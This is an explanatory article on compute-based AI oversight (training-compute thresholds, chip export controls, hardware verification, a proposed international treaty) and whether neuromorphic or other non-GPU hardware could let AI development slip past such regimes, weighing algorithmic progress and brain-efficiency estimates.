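# Non-GPU computing and the limits of compute-based AI oversight

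## How compute-based oversight of AI works

Compute-based oversight, also called compute governance, is the regulation of advanced artificial intelligence through the hardware that trains and runs it. Governments that practise it count the arithmetic operations that go into an AI model, restrict the sale of specialised chips, or require owners of large computing clusters to report what they have. The approach developed around digital chips descended from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which run nearly all leading AI systems. Engineers are also working on other kinds of hardware, including chips modelled on nervous tissue, analog and optical processors, and living neurons grown on electrodes. Some researchers hope to reproduce a whole brain in software. Whether any of these could produce dangerous AI that escapes oversight depends first on what the oversight measures and why.

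### Training, operations and chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. In training, a computer feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many millions of times. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

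Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers in a standard digital format. FLOP counts total operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text: two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference needs only the two prediction operations per parameter, or about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token for the same model. A single answer takes little compute, but models produce so many that inference uses most of the world's AI compute, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues noted in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues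 at length for this kind of oversight.

Accelerators are chips specialised for this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the common yardstick in policy writing, performs up to 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to order. For the most advanced accelerators, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. Foundries name each generation of their technology, or process node, by a nominal length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of the policy proposals, reports that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were making cutting-edge processors below 7 nanometres in 2023. Foundries print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. An accelerator also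 needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and keep it supplied with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. A regulator tracing where the world's AI chips go can therefore start from a short list of companies.

### Why compute looks governable

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Advocates of compute governance single out hardware because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and the other inputs mostly are not.

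Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. Sastry and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, it draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. That load requires a grid connection, permits and an industrial building with large cooling plant, most of which a satellite can photograph. They acknowledge that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

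A chip is excludable because whoever holds it can stop others from using it, for example by unplugging it. Information is not excludable in this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Its October 2022 ban on sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations had the advantage of targeting physical objects. Smugglers have moved some chips through third countries, but Ansari cites an assessment that the controls have mostly curbed the spread of the best ones.

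Compute is quantifiable, unlike a research team's talent, because an inspector can count chips and multiply by their rated speed. Amazon's 20,000 H100s could together perform at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole cluster for at least 58 days, and in practice much longer, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

Sastry and colleagues add a fourth property, the concentration of the supply chain. It mainly strengthens the other three, because a few manufacturers are easier to monitor than a few thousand, and it is easier to deny someone chips when only a few companies make them.

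Compute-based oversight assumes that a dangerous model requires a very large training run, and that such a run requires digital chips that are scarce and hard to make. The record since 2010 supports this assumption well. The compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, while the price-performance of GPUs took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by buying ever larger clusters, because the returns were predictable. Researchers have found that a network's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow, a pattern described by "scaling laws". Attempts to do without big clusters have lagged far behind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of the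 scale of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

A scaling law holds for a given architecture and training algorithm. It describes how much computation a certain kind of network needs, but not whether that computation has to run on a GPU. Developers used GPUs because they were the best hardware available for it.

### The main instruments and their numbers

Two kinds of rule follow from this reasoning. Compute thresholds attach duties to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. Hardware controls apply to the chips themselves, regardless of location or use. The table draws on Sastry and colleagues and Ansari for most of the government measures. The treaty in the last row comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted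 it article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

| Instrument | Status | What it measures | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Training total | 10^25 FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Training total | 10^26 operations |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Training total; speed of a cluster | 10^26 operations (10^23 for models of mainly biological sequence data); 10^20 operations per second |
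| US export controls | In force since October 2022 | Rated performance of a chip; type of chipmaking equipment | A performance limit per chip |
| MIRI's treaty | Proposal | Training total; capacity of a cluster | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring above 10^22; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if the compute used to train it exceeds a set threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The American threshold is ten times higher and now exists only in state law. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. New York and Illinois have also enacted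 frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

There is disagreement about how high the training-compute threshold should be. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that relies only on a 10^26 threshold can therefore miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to the lower threshold a few days earlier. He expects it to burden smaller developers and said leading models were near 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes's *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs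 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for most of the proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. How much compute dangerous capabilities need seems the right test, because a threshold fails when models trained with less compute have those capabilities. Some frontier models below 10^26 do not prove that this has happened at 10^25 or 10^24, but they do show that a threshold can become less effective even when developers use ordinary chips.

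MIRI's draft goes much further than any law. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, had already used about three times that much. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from on-site inspectors from both countries. The draft also limits the size of clusters, which makes the training ban harder to break. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. Anyone who wanted to break the ban faster would need a larger cluster, and the draft gives countries 120 days to find all such clusters and move them into declared facilities. More chips would be sold in the meantime, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

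### What the hardware can verify today

These numbers need to be checked, but the EU, the US and the UK currently rely on figures that developers report themselves. To assess which technical checks could be built, Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Seven of the mechanisms monitor what chips are doing, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce limits.

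The oversight methods that can be deployed now are mostly administrative. Cloud companies already keep billing records of who used which chips and for how long. Software can distinguish AI training from other workloads with 95% accuracy when customers aren't trying to disguise it. Electricity use can reveal large clusters, but not whether they are training AI or running a climate simulation. A near-term method would locate a chip by timing its replies to trusted servers, since no signal can travel faster than light. It will take longer to develop on-chip meters that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable a chip when its licence lapses. The most speculative proposal is a lock that would allow a training run only if several governments approved it.

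A treaty between rivals would depend most on the mechanisms that are still immature. A regulator can order a domestic cloud company to hand over its records, but China cannot order an American company to do so, and the United States cannot order a Chinese one. Ansari uses an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, then four more years before enough of the world's chips have them. If work began in 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread enough in the early 2030s. By then governments may no longer be able to require them, because their leverage depends on a handful of companies making all the advanced chips. Ansari expects that leverage to be lost between about 2032 and 2036, as training spreads across ordinary internet connections and countries under export controls build their own factories. Either date leaves little margin, though the two dates come from a pessimistic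 and an optimistic scenario, and no one has measured the trend behind them. The ratings are also one researcher's reading of published work.

All 20 ratings concern hardware for training and running today's large neural networks. Ansari lists as a limitation that neuromorphic, quantum and optical computing are "not systematically addressed", and mentions other researchers' argument that governing neuromorphic chips is already urgent. The omission is reasonable for a study of what regulators could build in the next decade, but it means that Ansari's reasons for the window closing all concern conventional chips. A rival kind of hardware would be another reason, and nobody has estimated when it might arrive.

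### Why the length of a regime matters

Proposals to slow AI down differ widely in how long they must work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean want AI companies to cap the share of their compute that goes into making models more capable, and auditors to check that they do. They estimate that this would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and they would use that year to set up something more durable. Eli Lifland, whose organisation published their plan, argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risks very small takes many years of slowdown. MIRI's draft allows for a halt of "potentially decades". Some imagined arrangements have no end date, such as a monopoly in which one government or coalition holds the only advanced AI and stops everyone else from building it.

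Regulators can reasonably base a five-year oversight regime on today's hardware. New accelerators take years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace the old ones. If an unfamiliar type of machine were to matter in 2031, a working prototype would very likely exist already, and regulators could examine it.

Compute thresholds become less effective over time as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, improvements would offset the hundredfold gap between their two training thresholds in a little over four years. A developer could then match today's 10^24 FLOP model with less than 10^22 FLOP, below the level at which developers must ask permission. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting not only chips but also research into better algorithms, which they call regrettable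 but think necessary.

Hardware has no such steady trend to extrapolate. GPUs became the standard machine for training neural networks only around 2010 to 2012. If governments had signed a twenty-year treaty on AI hardware in 2006, they would have had little reason to include graphics cards, and the treaty would have run until 2026.

A long-lived regime can amend its definitions. Sastry and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing which computing technologies to control. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, after which the United States and China must both agree to the change. Amendment works if inspectors learn of a new machine in time and the two governments agree about it. An ordinary arms treaty can tolerate occasional delays, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived India, Pakistan, Israel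 and North Korea becoming nuclear powers, but MIRI believes a ban on superintelligence cannot survive one failure.

While GPUs are on sale, companies have little reason to invest in an unproven substitute. Once the ban puts GPUs in guarded facilities, every researcher and government shut out of them has a motive to look for a substitute, and more time to find one. Scher and colleagues see the same danger in software, where a treaty that covered only machine learning might push researchers toward methods outside its definitions. If such a method needed far fewer AI chips, they write, the agreement would probably need updating and enforcement could become much harder.

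## What it would take for a machine to fall outside oversight

A substitute for the GPU would weaken oversight only if it created a gap in supply, measurement or detection. A supply gap exists when someone can build the machine without the suppliers that the regime controls. A measurement gap exists when the regime's unit of measurement misses or understates what the machine does. A detection gap exists when the machine lacks the physical signs, such as high power use and heat, that inspectors use to find data centres.

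### How the gaps differ

Any of these gaps can occur alone. For example, a country under export controls could build its own factories and fill a hall with digital accelerators made on an older process node. No foreign company could block the project, so there would be a supply gap. But inspectors could still count the chips' operations, because the chips would multiply and add like any others. The hall would also be easier to find, because the chips would need more electricity than H100s for the same work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that further hardware controls will strengthen the incentive for rival countries to build their own computing industries.

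If a company ordered a warehouse full of neuromorphic chips from TSMC, the foundry could refuse the order, and a satellite could photograph the cooling plant. The only gap in oversight would be measurement. The units in these chips exchange brief signals called spikes, and a treaty that limits clusters by H100-equivalents would have no agreed rate for converting spikes into H100s.

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers that together draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charger, and no satellite could pick them out. But Nvidia designed them, TSMC made them, and anyone can look up their speed.

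How much a gap matters depends on the rule. The EU's threshold relies on measurement, so a measurement gap alone could defeat it. Export controls rely on both suppliers and a chip's rated performance. A treaty like MIRI's would use every available method, so a machine would need all three gaps to escape it completely. The human brain has all three, because no foundry makes it, it does not work in floating-point operations, and it runs on about 20 watts.

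### Problems that look similar

Better algorithms can weaken compute-based oversight without any new kind of hardware. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about eleven times as many. DeepSeek saved compute partly with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the network for each token, and partly by doing some arithmetic at lower precision. A compute threshold based on Llama could miss DeepSeek. Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, because every operation still ran on a chip they know how to count.

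Another way is to pool many consumer chips. Gaming cards are GPUs too, and they come from the same few foundries. They are hard to track because they are numerous and scattered, but the slow connections between them make them hard to use together. Decentralised training has remained far behind the frontier.

Digital accelerators that are not GPUs, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), can be overseen in much the same way as GPUs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists the two together as objects of compute governance. The US export-control measure, total processing performance (TPP), can be calculated for any chip of this sort. It is twice the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers,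 so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. *Alternative Paradigms of Computation* (Gasarch, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) surveys fifteen alternatives to standard computers and lists custom digital circuits alongside optical, chemical and DNA computing, so knowing that a machine is "alternative" in that sense is of very little help to a regulator deciding whether it falls outside oversight.

A digital chip can be efficient and still be measurable. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that compute thresholds cannot deal with neuromorphic chips, and its main example is IBM's NorthPole, which is digital. In the benchmark it cites, sixteen NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter language model at 28,356 tokens per second and produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an H100 set up to give the fastest single reply. Kashif and colleagues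 take this as evidence that FLOP-based measures overlook what such chips can do.

But NorthPole is a digital chip that does not use spikes. At two operations per parameter, the model needs about 6 × 10^9 operations per token on any digital chip, so the sixteen cards performed about 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second, which inspectors could count. The cards used 4-bit integers, which a law limited to floating-point arithmetic would not cover, but legislators could fix this by changing the definition. NorthPole's low power use might contribute to a detection gap. The argument for a measurement gap is stronger for chips that use spikes, because their units stay idle until a signal arrives and the amount of work depends on the input.

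### A yardstick for rival machines

One way to judge whether a rival machine could matter is to estimate how much conventional hardware it would have to replace. That amount depends on utilisation, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes as the speed a company achieves divided by the peak on the specification sheet. Engineers have to work hard to keep utilisation steady as chips get faster and training runs use more of them. An H100 with a peak of 990 trillion FLOP per second and 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The table converts the main thresholds into H100-years at this rate. Its costs assume MIRI's price of about $31,000 per chip, and its power figures assume about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

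| Training total | Where it appears | H100-years | Cost of enough chips to finish in a year | Their power use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | 8,000 | $250 million | 10 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 800 | $25 million | 1 megawatt |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's proposed ban | 80 | $2.5 million | 100 kilowatts |
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's proposed monitoring | 0.8 | About $30,000 (one chip) | About 1 kilowatt |

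At this more realistic speed, the sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored need five years for 10^24 FLOP, not two.

If a new kind of device could do useful training work at a thousandth of the speed of an H100, its owner would need 80,000 of them to match a 10^24 FLOP run within a year, and would have to connect them well enough to keep them all busy. A single impressive device in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a run of this size is feasible without GPUs. The calculation also assumes that the device trains the same kind of network. If it learns by some other procedure, the only fair measure is the size of the GPU run that would have produced an equally capable system.

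### Training a system, running a copy, and learning in use

Running a finished model takes much less computation than training one. The earlier example, a model with 100 billion parameters, takes 480 H100-years to train. Producing ten tokens a second with it, faster than most people read, takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about half a percent of what one H100 delivers at 40% utilisation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives an older example, an image classifier that needed about a billion times more computation to train than to classify one picture. Memory is a tighter limit on running large models. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the 100-billion-parameter model fills 50 gigabytes, and the machine has to read all of it for each token.

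Training also demands more from the hardware than running a model does, because it has to store intermediate results and repeatedly make small changes to billions of parameters. A new kind of chip could therefore become good at running models long before anyone could train a large one on it.

A machine that can only run models is dangerous if someone else has already trained a dangerous model and the machine's owner can get a copy, either because the developer published it or because someone stole it. Once such a model exists, a training threshold doesn't help, but protecting the model's files and limiting how many copies people can run do. One copy might be enough to help plan a biological attack. Automating AI research would probably take many thousands of copies working at once, which would require a great deal of hardware. A machine that can train dangerous systems is a more serious problem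 for a long-lived regime, because it could produce a new dangerous model even if every existing one were secured.

Many neuromorphic chips fit neither description because, as Kashif and colleagues point out, they keep adjusting the strength of their connections while in use. Such a chip has no separate training run to report and no final set of parameters for an auditor to examine. It could pass an inspection and behave differently a month later.

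This makes it difficult to audit medical devices or self-driving cars, which are among the intended uses, but it is less clear that it could lead to catastrophe. A device that performed a trillion operations per second and learned continuously for ten years would reach about 3 × 10^20 operations, about one-thirtieth of MIRI's monitoring threshold. Continuous learning would matter more if thousands of devices pooled what they learned, or if the device started from a copied model that was already close to dangerous.

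### What a 20-watt brain proves

Carlsmith wrote the brain report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to an estimate based on the brain's mechanisms. Each second, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes pass through the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce each event's contribution, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

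Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, can be used to estimate an upper bound on the brain's computation. Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University and later a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed this in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020). At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If each FLOP requires at least one erasure, the brain can do the equivalent of at most that many FLOP/s. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Neuroscientists have no consensus on these questions, and Carlsmith warned readers to treat the numbers as tentative.

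The central estimate is close to the peak speed of one H100, which draws 700 watts. That would make the brain about 35 times as energy-efficient. But if the right number is 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain is about 3,500 times as efficient, and if it is 10^13, the H100 is already more efficient than the brain. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the brain is more efficient than a chip on sale today, though people often cite its efficiency as if it had been measured. They are also estimates of how much computation would be enough for a digital computer to match the brain. The brain itself may not perform anything like these operations, and a cleverer program might need fewer.

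The same estimates give a rough figure for the computation involved in learning. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain working at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of thirty. The full range is 10^22 to 10^26, which covers every threshold in the table above. An adult's education may therefore involve no more computation than a training run that regulators would consider small. The brain also uses much less energy, about 5 megawatt-hours over those thirty years, while 80 H100s and their servers would use about 900 in the year they need for 10^24 FLOP. However, evolution shaped the infant brain over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of the work of learning to attribute to that.

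The human brain shows that physics allows a machine with human-level abilities that uses very little power and needs no advanced chip factory. Engineers may not be able to build one, because they do not know how the brain learns and cannot copy the process by which it grows. Hardware alone has not been enough in the past either. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a chip costing about $10,000 reached 10^14 FLOP/s and that Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached 4 × 10^17. Both were fast enough to match a person on some plausible estimates, but nobody had the software to make them do it.

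### How better algorithms lower the bar

Software progress keeps reducing the compute that a given capability needs, so a rival machine that can use that progress can eventually match the capabilities of today's GPU clusters with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes both better data and better algorithms in that progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the rate. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, then assumed that

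capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b,

where k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

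If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling sixfold a year, a model that now takes 8,000 H100-years would take 80 after about two and a half years and one after five. A single chip could then do in a year what now takes a $250 million cluster. But the sixfold figure is very uncertain. One Llama family implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50.

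Other estimates differ just as widely. The threefold annual reduction that Scher and colleagues cite would lengthen the five years to eight. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and estimated an annual reduction by a factor of 16 to 60. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. The reader expected that removing them would bring the estimate back towards the older ones. For oversight, though, it matters how soon others can reproduce a dangerous model with little compute, even if its first developer used more than necessary.

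The newest evidence comes from inside a leading company. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, but still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish thinks progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs. In a discussion of Anthropic's disclosure started by backslashN, one user concluded that covert projects would be easier than treaty planners had assumed, and that a pause could not last as long.

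There are good reasons not to extend these trends all the way down to a tiny machine. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large training runs, and Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's most effective innovations worked best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues use a formula that assumes the same gain at every scale, because they did not have enough data to test this.

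Algorithmic progress may also slow when growth in compute slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats algorithmic progress as partly dependent on investment in compute, since researchers need hardware to test their ideas. If this is right, a ban on large clusters would also slow the algorithmic improvements that make small clusters dangerous.

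Some advances in AI may also fail to transfer to unconventional hardware. Better training data should help almost any learning machine, but a technique for low-precision arithmetic on Nvidia chips may be useless to a machine that computes with light or living cells.

### The argument in five premises

Non-GPU computing could defeat compute-based oversight only if all of the following are true. "Dangerous" here means able to cause catastrophic harm, for example by automating AI research or greatly aiding a biological or cyber attack.

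1. Some non-GPU method can produce or run a dangerous system.
2. It can do so at a reachable scale and cost.
3. People can build it without the controlled suppliers.
4. The measures in force miss it.
5. Other detection fails, and governments do not adapt the rules in time.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, so their probabilities multiply. For illustration, a 50% chance for each premise would put the whole argument at about 3%, and an 80% chance for each would put it at about a third. The premises are also connected. If someone discovered how to get brain-like efficiency from simple materials, then low cost, independence from TSMC and low power use would all become likely together.

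The best case for the argument combines several sources that each support part of it. Carlsmith's estimates make it hard to deny that an efficient non-GPU machine is possible in principle, though they were made to study AI timelines, not oversight. Kashif and colleagues say that export controls based on compute thresholds could miss neuromorphic chips entirely. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says that controls encourage the countries they target to develop alternatives. After decades of algorithmic progress, a machine that looks far too weak today might be strong enough. For anyone who shares MIRI's view that a ban cannot survive one failure, even a small chance of all this is worth guarding against.

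But the same algorithmic progress also helps people with ordinary GPUs. If dangerous training ever needs only a few dozen H100s, a group that wants to evade a treaty will have little reason to invent an optical computer, because millions of conventional AI chips already exist. Unconventional hardware would matter most if an oversight regime had secured nearly all of those chips, which no government has come close to doing.

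The hardware's novelty also makes it hard to produce at scale. Kashif and colleagues, who want regulators to take neuromorphic computing seriously, describe a young supply chain with small production runs, high engineering costs and trouble scaling up. A technology that overcame these problems would have ordinary commercial value, and its makers would probably advertise it long before anyone secretly used it to build something dangerous. Regulators would then have time to update their definitions, which Sastry and colleagues recommend doing periodically. They could also consider what models can do alongside how much computation went into them, an approach McCandlish favours, according to IT之家.

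For a regime lasting five or ten years, the objections seem much stronger than the argument. Large-scale training on unfamiliar hardware would require several breakthroughs and then a manufacturing industry, and little of that could happen unnoticed. This judgement is less certain over thirty or forty years, especially if a ban on GPUs has also removed the commercial market that would normally bring a rival machine into public view. A machine for running copied models would face fewer obstacles than one for training, because it would only have to hold a stolen or published model in memory and run it fast enough to be useful.

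## Neuromorphic computing

Engineers have been building neuromorphic chips since the late 1980s, mainly hoping to match the brain's low power use. Kashif and colleagues base their argument against compute thresholds on these chips. Whether the argument holds depends on how the chips compute and what anyone has trained for them.

### How a spiking neuron works

In an ordinary neural network, every unit outputs a number at every step, and each connection multiplies that number by a weight. A spiking unit outputs only 1 (a spike) or 0 (silence), but it also keeps a running charge. The most common model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, write one version of it as

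v(t+1) = λ·v(t) − V·s(t) + x(t+1).

Here v is the unit's charge, x is the incoming signal, λ is the share of the charge that is kept from one step to the next, and V is the firing threshold. The output s(t) is 1 if v(t) has reached V and 0 otherwise, so a unit that fires loses V from its charge.

Suppose λ is 0.9, V is 1, and the unit receives 0.4 at every step. Its charge rises from 0.4 to 0.76 and then to 1.08, so the unit fires at the third step. The charge then drops to 0.38, and the unit fires again at the sixth step. If the input is only 0.05, the charge levels off at 0.5 and the unit never fires.

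When a unit fires, the chip adds a weight to the charge of every unit connected to it. Each addition is a synaptic operation, and a silent unit causes none. If 1,000 units each connect to 1,000 others, an ordinary chip performs a million multiplications and a million additions per step. A spiking chip with 20 active units performs 20,000 additions. If all 1,000 units fire, it performs a million additions and also has to deliver all the spikes, so most of the saving disappears. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, likewise bases the efficiency case for these chips on most units being silent at any instant.

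Language models are a harder case because their units pass on fairly precise numbers, and a spike carries only one bit. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) spreads each 8-bit number over seven time slots. About 64% of the slots turned out to be empty, so about 2.5 additions replace each multiplication. An 8-bit multiplication is roughly equivalent to seven or eight additions, so the gain is modest. In their simulations, a chip that worked this way cut power use by a little under half compared with one doing ordinary 8-bit arithmetic.

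Reported energy savings are larger on small tasks. Kashif and colleagues cite a result in which Intel's Loihi 2 chip used about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, against 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU. The GPU used at least 4,000 times as much energy, but recognising one digit leaves most of its circuits idle. *The rise of brain-like computers and the role of photonics* (Hogan, 2024) reports a factor of 16 for deep-learning tasks, from a study that Intel partly funded.

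### Spiking chips, mixed-signal chips and NorthPole

The word "neuromorphic" covers machines that pose quite different problems for a regulator. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 are digital chips that handle spikes. Loihi 2 has 128 cores and room for about a million neurons and 120 million synapses, or connections. Its spikes can also carry a number, which makes them more like ordinary messages than nerve impulses (*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, 2026). SpiNNaker2, developed at the Technical University of Dresden, is even closer to a conventional computer. Its 152 small general-purpose processors, of the ARM type used in phones, simulate neurons in software, and it also has accelerators for both spiking and ordinary neural networks.

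BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, is a mixed-signal system in which each neuron is an analog circuit and only the spikes travel as digital messages. A neuron's charge is a real voltage that leaks away through the circuit, so the chip doesn't have to calculate the equation above. Researchers have used the second version to imitate insect navigation circuits, according to *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026). An inspector could count the spikes that such a chip sends, but its neurons do no arithmetic to count. Analog memory arrays, which multiply with electric currents, raise a similar difficulty.

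The designers of IBM's NorthPole chip took only one idea from the brain, which was to keep memory next to computation. Each of the chip's 256 cores has its own memory and does ordinary arithmetic, mostly on 2-, 4- or 8-bit integers, instead of using spikes. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, did use spikes, and its million neurons ran on about 65 milliwatts.

### The largest machines

The largest spiking machines now have billions of simulated neurons.

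| Machine | Location | Chips | Maximum number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNcloud | Technical University of Dresden, since April 2025 | 35,000 SpiNNaker2 | 5 billion |
| Darwin Monkey | Zhejiang University, since August 2025 | 960 Darwin 3 | Over 2 billion |
| Hala Point | Sandia National Laboratories, since 2024 | 1,152 Loihi 2 | 1.15 billion |

EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action* gives the chip count for Dresden, and NEST Conference's *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025) gives the neuron count. In June 2026, TU Dresden's *Dresden Science Night 2026* (2026) still described the machine as the largest of its kind. Darwin Monkey and Hala Point each use about as much power as an electric kettle. Darwin Monkey draws about 2,000 watts, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed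 Neurons* (2025). Hala Point is the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts, according to Intel.

Journalists often compare these machines with animals by neuron count, which is the number of copies of a simple equation a machine can hold. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* puts Darwin Monkey roughly on a par with a macaque, and Hogan compares Hala Point with an owl. A neuron count doesn't show how the neurons connect or what they have learned, and an untrained network of two billion neurons can do nothing useful.

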